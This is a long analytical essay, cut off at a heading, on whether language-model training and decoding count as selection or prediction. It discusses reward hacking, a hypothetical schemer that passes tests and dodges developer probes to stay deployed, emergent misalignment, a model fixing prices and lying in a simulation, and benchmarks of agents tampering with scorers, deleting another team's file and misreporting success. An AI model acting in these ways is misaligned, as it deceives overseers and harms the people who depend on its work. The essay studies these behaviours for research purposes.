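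A better argument for including pretraining is that the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary in each context, and the update raises the probability of the token that comes next in the text and lowers the others. This is close to the coin example, in which the computer stored both hypotheses and reweighted them according to the evidence. On that reading, the tokens are the candidates and the existing text supplies the criterion. A defender of premise 1 can reasonably call pretraining selection in this sense, but it selects for a match with the frequencies of real text, which is one meaning of "prediction".

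The equations don't settle whether training is selection or prediction, because each of them fits both descriptions. The two stages of training do differ in their rewards. Suppose people write A, B and C with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A reward of $1/p$ for matching their text, where $p$ is the model's probability for that text, doesn't change a model that already has those probabilities. If C is the correct answer, a fixed reward for it, with no penalty, keeps pushing its probability towards 1, whatever people write.

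## What a history of selection shows about the trained model

Premise 4 of the argument for "selection" is that a description of a system should reflect, among other things, how the system came about. Taken literally, this supports the word "selected" rather than "selects". Birds near the coal-burning factories selected dark moths, but the moths didn't select anything. Likewise, training that selects among behaviours produces a selected model, and showing that the model itself selects takes a further argument.

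We might still learn something about a trained model from its history of selection. If training selected a model for passing tests, we can expect it to pass tests like the ones in training. The claim that the model aims to pass tests is stronger, because it implies that the model would look for another way to pass if the usual one stopped working. Several writers apply the idea of selection to AI to warn against moving from the first claim to the second.

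### What training rewards and what a model aims at

Alex Turner gave an early version of the warning in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". As *Optimisation* summarises it, what people call training an AI to maximise reward is more like shaping a system to take high-reward actions, without the system wanting reward. A model could still come to pursue reward, but Turner argues that the use of reward in training is not enough evidence that it does.

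Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about prediction on Astral Codex Ten. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem is thinking about carrying the one, not about reproduction or even about how a right answer leads to a good grade, a good job and eventually children. A monk can take a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for having children.

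Alexander then adds a second level. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, they learn largely by predicting the next sensory input and adjusting when they are wrong. A child learns addition partly because it predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". For language models, the AI companies correspond to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to predictive coding. Alexander concludes that humans are predictors on the same levels as AIs, and that the training signal doesn't describe the resulting thinking in either case.

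This means we can't infer that a model thinks about which token comes next from the fact that it was trained to predict, or that it thinks about reward from the fact that it was selected for high reward. The point therefore favours neither side of the dispute over names. But the comparison with reproduction is imperfect, because a base model working through a maths problem is predicting the next token at every step, whatever method it uses, while a person doing maths isn't reproducing while they do it.

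A thing's history may be better evidence of what it is for. According to *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024), a product gains a new function when its later development follows a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has left the basic product much the same, so on this account it is still only a water displacer. Language models meet this test for a new function, because developers use fine-tuning and RLHF to make them better at answering questions and giving advice.

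This argument keeps premise 4 and applies it to a model's whole history, but it supports calling the model a "question answerer" rather than a "selector". It also doesn't show whether the model has aims, since a thing can have a function without having aims, as Play-Doh does.

Grzankowski and colleagues also compare the phrase "just a next-token predictor" with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that selection acts only on genes. Critics reply that genes have to work together in a genome, and that an organism's development also depends on its surroundings. The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, which are copied, from interactors, whose dealings with the world determine which replicators spread. By analogy, a model assembles a paragraph token by token, but a list of tokens leaves out the structure that makes the paragraph a sensible answer. The analogy is loose because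 training changes a model's parameters rather than its tokens, so the parameters are more like genes than the tokens are.

They illustrate the explanatory gap with two systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone can't explain why only the first can name pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s. A defender of "predictor" can easily answer that one system predicts text about baseball and the other predicts text about baking. The example shows that "predictor" explains little until we say what the system predicts, and "selector" would have the same problem.

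### Three consequences of being selected

*Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions, as when a program plays Connect Four by searching through possible moves, from behaviour produced by selection, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. The post concludes that the products of selection generalise poorly to new conditions, can achieve results without intending them, and can result from a lot of search that an observer no longer sees.

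Some failures of language models fit the first consequence. When Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed the sum in its reasoning but began its reply with "No", then corrected itself and apologised. Anthropic attributes this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because the model treats them as trick questions. Models have also given bizarre answers to altered versions of well-known riddles. Both look like habits that work in familiar conditions but not elsewhere, much as a taste for sugar once helped people survive but now leads them to eat too much ice cream.

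But language models also handle many texts that nobody has written before. Training on a text strengthens both the memory of that text and any general rule that would have helped to predict it. The general rule applies to many other texts, so training strengthens it more overall. This suggests that poor generalisation comes from selection under narrow conditions, and that selection under varied conditions can favour general methods.

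A comment under the post adds that if conditions are complicated and differ from place to place, selection may most easily produce a system that makes its own predictions and adapts on the spot. In chess, for example, general rules of thumb lose games without some calculation of the position on the board. The post says that all predictive systems ultimately came from selection. If so, we can't tell from a history of selection whether a model is a bundle of reflexes or a planner. A planner might also generalise very capably towards a goal that its trainers never intended, which another commenter identifies as the main idea of the paper "Risks from Learned Optimisation".

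The second consequence, about intention, is true but limited, because selected systems need not have goals but some of them act as if they do. Anthropic imagines a company that trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The network might learn a simple routine that tries out different characters until one holds the user's attention. Users would then stay longer, even if none of the characters wanted them to. However, the same paper describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximise a business's profits, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. That behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning profit.

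Language models fit the third consequence best. A table that lists 7 beside 91 doesn't show how many numbers its maker tried. Similarly, a model can produce a good answer with little computation because its parameters already hold the results of training on trillions of tokens. Most of that training can only loosely be called "search", since gradient descent computes a direction instead of trying alternatives, but the computation still took place. Anyone who judges a model only by the computation it does during a reply will underestimate how much went into the answer.

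Some features of a heavily trained model may serve no purpose. When Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, the model wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Anthropic attributes this to the model drawing on characters from its pretraining text, many of whom are human. In Sober's terms, there may be selection of this way of talking without selection for it.

### Several motives for the same reward

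If a reward doesn't determine a model's aims, something else must help explain them. The behavioral selection model treats reinforcement learning as selection among cognitive patterns inside the network. On this account, a pattern's final influence depends on how much it causes behaviour that gets it selected, and on how likely it was to arise in the first place. The second factor works like the prior in Bayes' rule.

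One way to measure a pattern's influence in a given situation is to remove it and see how much the network's output changes. If the usual probabilities are $p_i$ and the probabilities without the pattern are $p^-_i$, then

$$\text{influence}=\sum_i p^-_i\log\frac{p^-_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose that a trained model gives the answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.37, 0.18 and 0.45, and that removing one pattern changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The pattern's influence is about 0.29. If removing it did not change the probabilities, its influence would be zero. The formula is only an illustration, because deleting part of a network may not remove anything that counts as one pattern.

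The theory's main example is a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. In the theory's causal graph, the agent's actions affect the tests and the score, and through them the reward. The reward affects how much influence a pattern will have when developers deploy the agent, and that influence then affects what happens in the world. An agent could have a motive concerning any point on this graph.

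For example, suppose a task is scored only by ten tests, without the reward model, and one test is faulty and fails correct programs. An agent that only wants to write the program its developers had in mind will pass nine tests. An agent that wants reward will find a way to pass all ten, and so will an agent that simply wants tests to pass. An agent that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible in the long run will also pass all ten if it works out that a high reward will preserve its influence until it has more power. In the theory, this last kind of agent is called a schemer.

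Developers might try to tell these agents apart by credibly offering a high reward for doing something harmful.

| What the agent wants | Tests passed | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| To do what its developers intended | 9 | Refuses |
| To get reward | 10 | Accepts |
| To pass tests | 10 | Depends on its other motives |
| To produce paperclips in the long run | 10 | Refuses, so that developers will still deploy it |

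The last three motives earn the same reward, so reward alone cannot favour one over another. Under the replicator equation, they would keep their initial proportions relative to one another. The prior therefore matters a great deal, but the considerations that bear on it conflict. A single general motive might take fewer parameters than many special ones. Pursuing reward directly takes less reasoning than scheming, but there are far more long-term goals that could lead to scheming than ways of wanting reward. The theory doesn't quantify any of these considerations.

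Developers add another round of selection when they discard or retrain agents that accept the offer. This removes the agent that wants reward and keeps the agent they hoped for. It also keeps the schemer if the schemer recognises what the offer is for.

The theory defines a motive so broadly that it can describe any behaviour, since one could credit an agent with a separate motive for each thing it does in each situation. This lets the theory treat reflexes and plans in the same way, but a motive in this sense summarises behaviour and is not evidence of an aim inside the network. The theory would also work badly if early accidents have lasting effects. For example, an agent that loses points for a crude trick early in training may never try a subtler version that would have earned more.

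### Choosing among characters

Anthropic's persona selection model gives a more specific account of the prior. In this account, post-training refines a character called the Assistant, and training on a reply to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply.

This would explain a finding that researchers call emergent misalignment. When they trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to produce statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Nobody trained the models to produce these statements, but one might expect the first kind from a malicious programmer and the second from a Victorian naturalist.

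Bayes' rule shows how the inference could work. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 98 per cent to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 2 per cent to its being a saboteur. If a careful programmer leaves a certain security hole in one program out of a hundred, and a saboteur leaves it in half, a single program with that hole raises the probability of a saboteur from 2 per cent to about 50. If the user had asked for insecure code, both would have written it, and the probability would have stayed at 2 per cent.

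When researchers trained models on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to ask for it explicitly, the models no longer became broadly misaligned. Anthropic compares the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The same outputs led to different models in different contexts, which is a good reason not to infer a model's aims from a list of the outputs that training favoured.

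On this account, pretraining for prediction supplies the characters and the knowledge of which traits go together, and post-training selects among them by making some characters more likely than others. The account works only if post-training draws on what the base model has already learned. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. It found that directions in a network's activity that were linked to character traits early in pretraining could still steer the model after post-training. Evidence on skills is mixed. Anthropic cites one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning.

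A strict version of the account treats the post-trained model as a pure predictor that has only changed its estimate of who is speaking. Some behaviour outside chat supports this. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model continued the sentence as though it were part of a data file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem.

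A coin-flip test counts against the strict version. The researchers wrote a user's message saying that if a coin landed heads, the model would solve an easy probability problem, and if it landed tails, the model would help to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants with different tasks, the model gave much more probability to the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whether that was heads or tails. Its base model typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

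Only the base model's figure is a sensible estimate of how a fair coin lands. One could still describe the post-trained model as predicting a text whose author shares the Assistant's preferences, but the model may have written the only such text. Anthropic itself thinks the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### Passing the check without doing the task

If a faulty test can reward the wrong behaviour, training may select for passing checks instead of doing the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often current models act this way, as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among recent models, the rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat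 Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more results, including 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Small differences between models mean little, because the estimates are imprecise. For example, the cheating rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8.

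The results show that current models still sometimes complete a task on paper without doing it properly, and that some models cheat far more than others. The tracker tests finished models, so its results can't show whether a model cheats because training rewarded cheating, because it is playing a careless character, or because it misunderstood the task. Organisations that study cheating often say explicitly that they are not measuring motives. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, applies the label without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says that a test's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model's intent may be.

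Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Stern warnings against cheating reduced the overall rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more after a warning. The size of the drop suggests that training gave most of these models a tendency to cheat that depends on the situation, rather than a reflex that ignores instructions. A single cheating rate can't fully describe such a tendency.

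Low rates are also ambiguous because developers test their models before release and retrain those that behave badly, which selects for models that do well on tests. Such a model might be honest in general, or it might behave well only when a situation looks like a test. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, but a model could still recognise the style of a test.

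Records of real use avoid this problem. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work, and found serious misrepresentation of success in about 2 per cent. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. So the behaviour occurs outside staged tests, but the figure isn't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and the definition differ.

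To show that training selected for passing checks, researchers would need to compare two copies of a model trained identically except that one had a faulty checker. If only that copy later cheated on new tasks, the faulty checker would be the likely cause. The copy's goal could still be reward, passing tests, or something else that a high score would help it get.

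## Whether producing text is selection

The parameters stay fixed once training ends, so any later selection has to happen while a system is producing text. Premise 2 of the argument for "selection" is that producing text is a way of selecting among possible outputs. But systems produce text in several ways, and the premise fits some much better than others.

### Reshaping and drawing

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) separates two operations in choosing a token. The software turns the network's distribution into a new one, then draws a token from that. To explain the draw, Aboulalaâ imagines a line of length one, divided so that each token's piece is as long as its probability, and a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on the line. In the three-answer example, if we treat each answer as one token, A's piece takes up 60 per cent of the line.

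Reshaping changes the lengths of the pieces before the dart lands. Three settings control it:

- Temperature, written $T$, raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier, and a temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities.
- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, removes the rest and rescales.
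- Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and rescales. The group may contain only one or two tokens after "The capital of France is" but a great many after "The story begins with".

Greedy decoding does without the dart and always takes the most probable token.

| Setting | A | B | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
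| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Top-k with $k=2$ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Top-p with $p=0.9$ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every setting here that favours likely text moves away from the correct answer. If A had been correct, the same settings would have helped.

Greedy decoding, top-k and top-p all meet the three conditions for selection. The network computes a probability for every token, and the software compares these probabilities and keeps the most probable tokens. Temperature changes the tokens' shares without removing any tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the change is exactly one round of the replicator equation in which each token's fitness is its own probability. A's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and dividing by the average fitness of 0.46 gives a new share of 0.78. All these methods select for being probable, whether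 or not the answer is right.

Drawing a token resembles genetic drift rather than selection. As in Bottou and Schölkopf's imaginary machine, each token comes up in proportion to its share, so any change is due to chance. Aboulalaâ describes the random number used in the draw as "a plain uniform variable carrying no information about language".

In practice, software often makes the draw in a way that looks more like a contest. It adds a random number to every token's logit and takes the token with the highest total:

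$$\text{token}=\arg\max_i\left(\frac{y_i}{T}+G_i\right),\qquad G_i=-\log(-\log U_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the logit and each $U_i$ is a separate random number between 0 and 1. The formula picks the token with the highest total after adding what statisticians call Gumbel noise. With this noise, it picks each token exactly as often as the dart would hit its piece, so comparing the tokens doesn't change their probabilities.

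Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, doesn't always produce the most likely text. Suppose a reply can begin with "Yes", with probability 0.6, or "No", with probability 0.4. Two equally likely endings can follow "Yes", but only one can follow "No". Greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and produces a reply with probability 0.3, although the "No" reply has probability 0.4. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts, extending each by one token, keeping the most probable results and repeating. This is cumulative selection, and it resembles natural selection more closely than other ways of producing text do. Beam search works well for translation, but in open-ended writing it selects for text that readers don't want. Aboulalaâ notes that it tends to produce short, repetitive or bland text there, and that conversational systems had abandoned it by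 2026.

Conversational systems now usually draw tokens after adjusting temperature and top-p. For programmers who use their models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default temperature to 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. Some trimming is useful because the chance of drawing an unlikely token grows with the length of the reply. If 3 per cent of the probability at each step belongs to implausible tokens, a reply of 500 tokens will almost certainly include at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. So the usual system selects a little at each token, mostly against implausible ones, and otherwise leaves the choice to chance.

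### Several replies and a checker

Selection plays a much larger part when a system writes several complete replies. In best-of-n, it produces $n$ replies and returns the one that a scorer ranks highest. The replies all exist, the same scorer judges them, and a different scorer could pick a different one. Suppose that in the three-answer example the scorer is a perfect checker. The system returns C unless all $n$ attempts are wrong, so the probability of C is

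$$1-0.9^n$$

This is 0.57 for eight replies and 0.97 for 32. The same network gave C a probability of 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. Both methods select, but low temperature selects for probability and the checker selects for correctness.

There is a simple limit on how far best-of-n can move a system from its original distribution. Rank all possible replies by score, and let $u$ be the fraction of the model's replies that score no higher than a given reply. If no two replies tie, a single draw is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1, while the best of $n$ draws has a probability density of $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is then

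$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

In 2024 Ahmad Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact for any model, is only an upper bound. For eight replies the bound is 1.20 nats (one nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). The perfect checker in the example gives only two scores, so ties are common. If the system returns one of its wrong replies at random when it has no correct one, the divergence is about 0.67 nats. The bound keeps growing with $n$, but the divergence cannot exceed 2.30 nats, which is the divergence of a system that always answers C.

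Best-of-n is therefore a mild intervention by this measure. Doubling the number of replies from 32 to 64 raises the bound by less than 0.7 nats but doubles the amount of text the model has to generate.

### When the scorer makes mistakes

Few tasks have a perfect checker, and the effect of an imperfect one depends on the kind of mistake it makes. Suppose one checker has a one-in-ten chance of misjudging each reply, and the system returns any reply that passes. Another checker makes no random mistakes but always ranks B above C and C above A, perhaps because B sounds more confident.

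| Replies | Probability of C, perfect checker | Probability of C, random mistakes | Probability of C, B ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

When the scorer makes random mistakes, accuracy levels off at one half. Correct replies usually pass and wrong ones seldom do, but wrong replies are so much more common that, in this example, they make up half of those that pass. With the biased scorer, a second reply helps because the scorer correctly ranks C above A. More replies then make B almost certain to turn up, and the scorer ranks it first every time. The system is then selecting very effectively for the wrong thing, which researchers call overoptimisation.

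Majority voting, or taking the most common answer, selects for what the model already says most often, as a low temperature does. In the three-answer example, it returns A more reliably as the number of replies grows. It helps only when the model's most common answer tends to be right.

Some systems use another language model to make the comparison. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained small models to do this. The selector reads a problem and a numbered list of solutions, writes an analysis and ends with the number of the one it picks as best. For the mathematics version, the team used 37,000 problems that a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters solved less than half the time. Each training prompt contained 2 to 16 of that model's solutions, of which at least one but no more than half were correct. Reinforcement learning rewarded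 the selector for picking a correct solution.

In the main test, the selectors received eight solutions to each problem, all written by the same small model. The problems came from AIME and HMMT, two American mathematics competitions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The results are the percentage of problems for which the returned solution was correct.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
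|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 |
| Most common answer | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | – |
| Selector before training | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| Selector trained on mathematics | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| Selector trained on code | 57.1 | 44.6 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| Best possible choice | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

This is one of the clearest cases of selection in language models. Training changed only the selector and not the model that wrote the solutions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose from 48.8 to 65.0 per cent, because the selection criterion had changed.

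How well the selectors choose varies widely. On AIME 2024, the mathematics selector closed about 80 per cent of the gap between taking one solution and always choosing a correct one when one existed. It closed about 40 per cent on HMMT, and the code selector closed only 28 per cent on LiveCodeBench. On AIME, the mathematics selector led majority voting by only 1.7 points, or about half a problem in a year's set of 30, and the code selector did worse than voting in both years. HMMT is stronger evidence that the selector compares solutions, because voting gave no improvement there.

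Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the code selector learned less in part because its training signal was less reliable. A buggy program can pass a limited set of tests, and a correct one can fail because of its formatting. A faulty checker can therefore do harm both when it picks replies and when it trains a model to pick them. But the selectors also learned something general. Given solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mathematics selector reached 56.3 per cent on HMMT, where perfect selection would have scored 56.7.

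The selector also makes a prediction. If it picks solution 3, it can be wrong about whether that solution is correct, just as a reward model can be wrong about what a person will prefer. Such a system uses an estimate to select, so "prediction" and "selection" describe different parts of what it does.

### Selecting by what comes later

A filter on finished texts also affects which tokens appear in them, as in the example from Riis of a token whose share rises from 20 to 69 per cent. Riis uses the term "lookahead" for judging a token by whether the text is still acceptable some number of tokens later. If the model gives token $a$ the probability $p(a)$, and $s(a)$ is the chance that a text continuing with $a$ survives, the probability of seeing $a$ among the survivors is

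$$\tilde p(a)=\frac{p(a)\,s(a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,s(b)}$$

This has the form of the replicator equation, with survival as fitness. If every token has the same chance of survival, $s$ cancels, leaving the model's ordinary probabilities. Otherwise next-token prediction becomes selection, in the sense that what a token leads to can raise its probability.

Riis compares this with a baseline in which nothing filters the text. A model learns from a collection of writing, its output replaces some of the collection, a new model learns from the result, and so on. The chance that a word with frequency $p$ is absent from a batch of $M$ new tokens is $(1-p)^M$. A word that makes up one token in 10,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a batch of 10,000 tokens. Its expected frequency doesn't change, but once it has vanished from the whole collection it can't come back. For the simplest model,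 which draws words one at a time without regard to context, Riis shows that this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of drift in population genetics. The result supports the view that drawing tokens without a filter isn't selection.

A filter's long-run effect depends on what it rewards. Riis studies models that predict from a short window of preceding tokens and look a few tokens further ahead. Under "descriptive" publication, the models publish what they generate, and in any stable collection of text the lookahead makes no difference because the short window already captures everything there is to learn. Under "normative" publication, a rule rewards quality, correctness or novelty. If the rule requires patterns too long for the window, the collection can keep those patterns, and looking ahead continues to help. The extra structure is at most $L\log_2 s$ bits, where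 $L$ is the number of tokens of lookahead and $s$ here is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of five tokens and a lookahead of two, that is about 4.6 bits.

These theorems concern simple models that count sequences of words, and Riis doesn't claim that large language models follow the same dynamics. The step from filtered text to later models applies more generally because, as Riis points out, the pretraining loss pulls a new model towards the frequencies of the published texts. A model trained on the texts in the example would give the token a probability of about 0.69 without filtering or looking ahead. It would be estimating text frequencies, even though selection produced them.

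### Whether the network does the selecting

In best-of-n with a separate checker, the network writes the candidates and the checker picks one. Aboulalaâ makes a similar distinction for single tokens. The network outputs a whole distribution rather than a best word, and picking a word is a separate decision with its own standard of success. On this view, "selection" describes at most the software around the network.

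The best reply is that the software often has very little left to decide. The uncertainty that a draw resolves, measured in bits, is the entropy of the distribution:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.3 bits. If post-training raised C to 0.98 and left A and B with 0.01 each, it would be about 0.16 bits. The system would then answer C in 98 cases out of 100, and the explanation would lie almost entirely in the network. The boundary between network and sampler is also becoming less clear in practice, because several leading models now reject any sampling settings but their own, and Aboulalaâ suggests that developers tune the sampler together with the post-training. Still, this reply shows only that the network determines the answer, and the calculator that shows 56 does that too, without comparing 56 with anything.

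Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network's distribution leans towards what is good as well as what is common. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, they use "sampling" in a sense from psychology, to mean giving an answer without deliberating. They argue that such answers have a descriptive part, which reflects what is usual, and a prescriptive part, which reflects an ideal.

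Their neatest experiment uses a made-up hobby called glubbing. A prompt lists the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve centred on 45, with a grade next to each number. In some prompts the high numbers have the good grades, and in others the low ones do. When the team asked GPT-4 for the average, its answers stayed close to the true one in both kinds of prompt. When they asked for the first number that came to mind, the answers shifted towards the numbers with good grades, although they hadn't asked for a good number.

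They then tested 15 models on 500 real concepts, such as hours of television watched a day, asking separately for the average, the ideal and a single sample of each. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), a summary of the project, reports that the samples overwhelmingly lean towards the ideal, and that this tendency grows with model size and with post-training. In a medical test, the recovery times GPT-4 gave for patients were shorter than its own average more often than chance would explain.

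The evidence from real concepts was weak at first. *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), an earlier version of the study, covers 36 concepts with GPT-4. For television, the model's average was 3.36 hours, its ideal 1.85 and its mean sample 3.25. The mean sample was on the same side of the average as the ideal for 24 concepts, which would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But 32 of the 36 mean samples lie between 2 and 6, including 3.7 for the number of calories in a day. Someone who answered 3.6 to every question would also have scored 24 out of 36, so these results could reflect a habit of naming small numbers. The glubbing experiment avoids this problem because it kept the numbers the same and changed only how they were valued.

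The pull towards the ideal also appeared at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the most likely token, so it must come from the network's probabilities and not from random sampling. In a later talk, Sivaprasad went further and described language models as "value optimizers". Accurate prediction could also explain the pull. The experiments copy earlier ones in which people's first answers leaned towards an ideal, so a network that accurately predicted what people say would lean the same way. The pull grew with post-training, which suggests that reward adds something to it. Neither explanation requires the network to consider other numbers and reject them, and a lopsided distribution can't show that it did.

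### Changing the sampler, and choosing

If the draw happens outside the network, replacing the sampler would seem to leave the model the same. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers examines this assumption using the example of a model that replies "Blue" when someone asks for its favourite colour. He asks what the model would have replied if the person had asked for its favourite food instead.

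Beckers's answer is to ask the model about food, since the first draw has no bearing on what another prompt would have produced. Two other groups, whose work Beckers discusses, use the Gumbel contest instead. They record the random numbers from the first reply and reuse them with the new prompt, which keeps the imagined reply close to the actual one. Suppose a model is equally likely to pick any of 1,000 numbers under either of two prompts, and it picked 1 under the first. By Beckers's method, all 1,000 remain equally likely under the second, whereas a rule that requires closeness would make the model certain to pick 1 again.

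Beckers objects that the Gumbel method treats the sampler's workings as part of the explanation while assuming that one can swap them without changing the model. Beckers thinks people use "language model" to mean a set of probabilities, so any sampler that respects them will do. A different temperature changes the probabilities, so it effectively gives a different model. If the model also included the sampler's workings, a faithful account of why it wrote "Blue" might depend on when it ran, because an ordinary computer has no real randomness and computes its "random" numbers from something like the time of day.

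The other groups have a good practical reply, which is that reusing the random numbers makes comparisons between models depend less on luck, so researchers need fewer samples to see which is better. Beckers grants that closeness suits some purposes, and offers a way to impose it without the Gumbel method. The claim about temperature also depends on what "model" means. Beckers uses the word for the whole system, including the settings, the sampler and any post-training. The trained network itself has the same parameters at every temperature.

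Beckers's account is useful for premise 2. If the draw is a basic random event, then nothing about the answers beyond their probabilities explains why a system wrote B on one occasion and A on another. The bare draw has no further criterion, so it isn't selection. Reshaping and filtering do have criteria, and on Beckers's broad definition they are part of the model.

Others reject a stronger claim, that a model which selects also chooses. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't bear moral responsibility. On this argument, responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it does. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and must regard its actions as its own. A thermometer reading of 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that shows the wrong figure has malfunctioned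 but isn't mistaken. Keshet holds that the same is true of language models. Randomness doesn't make a model responsible either, because being unpredictable doesn't make an action the agent's own.

Keshet extends the argument to systems that write several solutions and pick one. These systems may keep the most frequent or most consistent solution, but they don't recognise the alternatives as competing reasons or endorse the winner. Keshet calls such processes "forms of statistical selection rather than genuine deliberation", and so still counts them as selection while denying that they are choices. Birds can select dark moths without deliberating, so a defender of premise 2 could accept Keshet's whole argument.

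Keshet describes training as next-token prediction on existing text and says that sampling plays no part in it, which isn't true of reinforcement learning. The selectors that Toshniwal and colleagues trained wrote their own analyses and were rewarded when their verdicts were correct. This weakens the claim that they could have learned to respond only to statistical regularities in language, though it doesn't make them responsible agents.

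The other weak point is Keshet's reply to functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or a reason is the part it plays in producing other thoughts and actions. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs wouldn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists care about the internal organisation that connects inputs to outputs, which can differ between two systems with identical outputs. A selector might choose between two proofs by comparing their steps, or by picking the longer one because it has learned that correct solutions tend to be longer. Its choices could be the same in either case, but only the first process would look anything like weighing reasons.

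## What interpretability research finds inside the network

Under Premise 4, a description should also reflect how a system operates. In an ordinary chatbot, the random draw and any checking of replies happen outside the network. The network itself selects only if its computation contains candidates and a criterion that favours some of them. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, have looked for something similar, namely signs that a model determines a later word before it outputs the words leading up to it.

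When a model is about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, it may not represent the line's final word until the line is nearly finished if it estimates only the next token. If it selects an ending, two or more possible endings should be active at once, and rhyme or sense should strengthen some relative to the others. Changing the required rhyme or sense should then change which ending the model selects.

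A network that represents a line's final word before reaching it could still be predicting. A poet who writes "like a starving rabbit" probably had "rabbit" in mind before writing "like", so anyone predicting the line word by word would be more accurate if they guessed the ending first.

### A rhyme before the line

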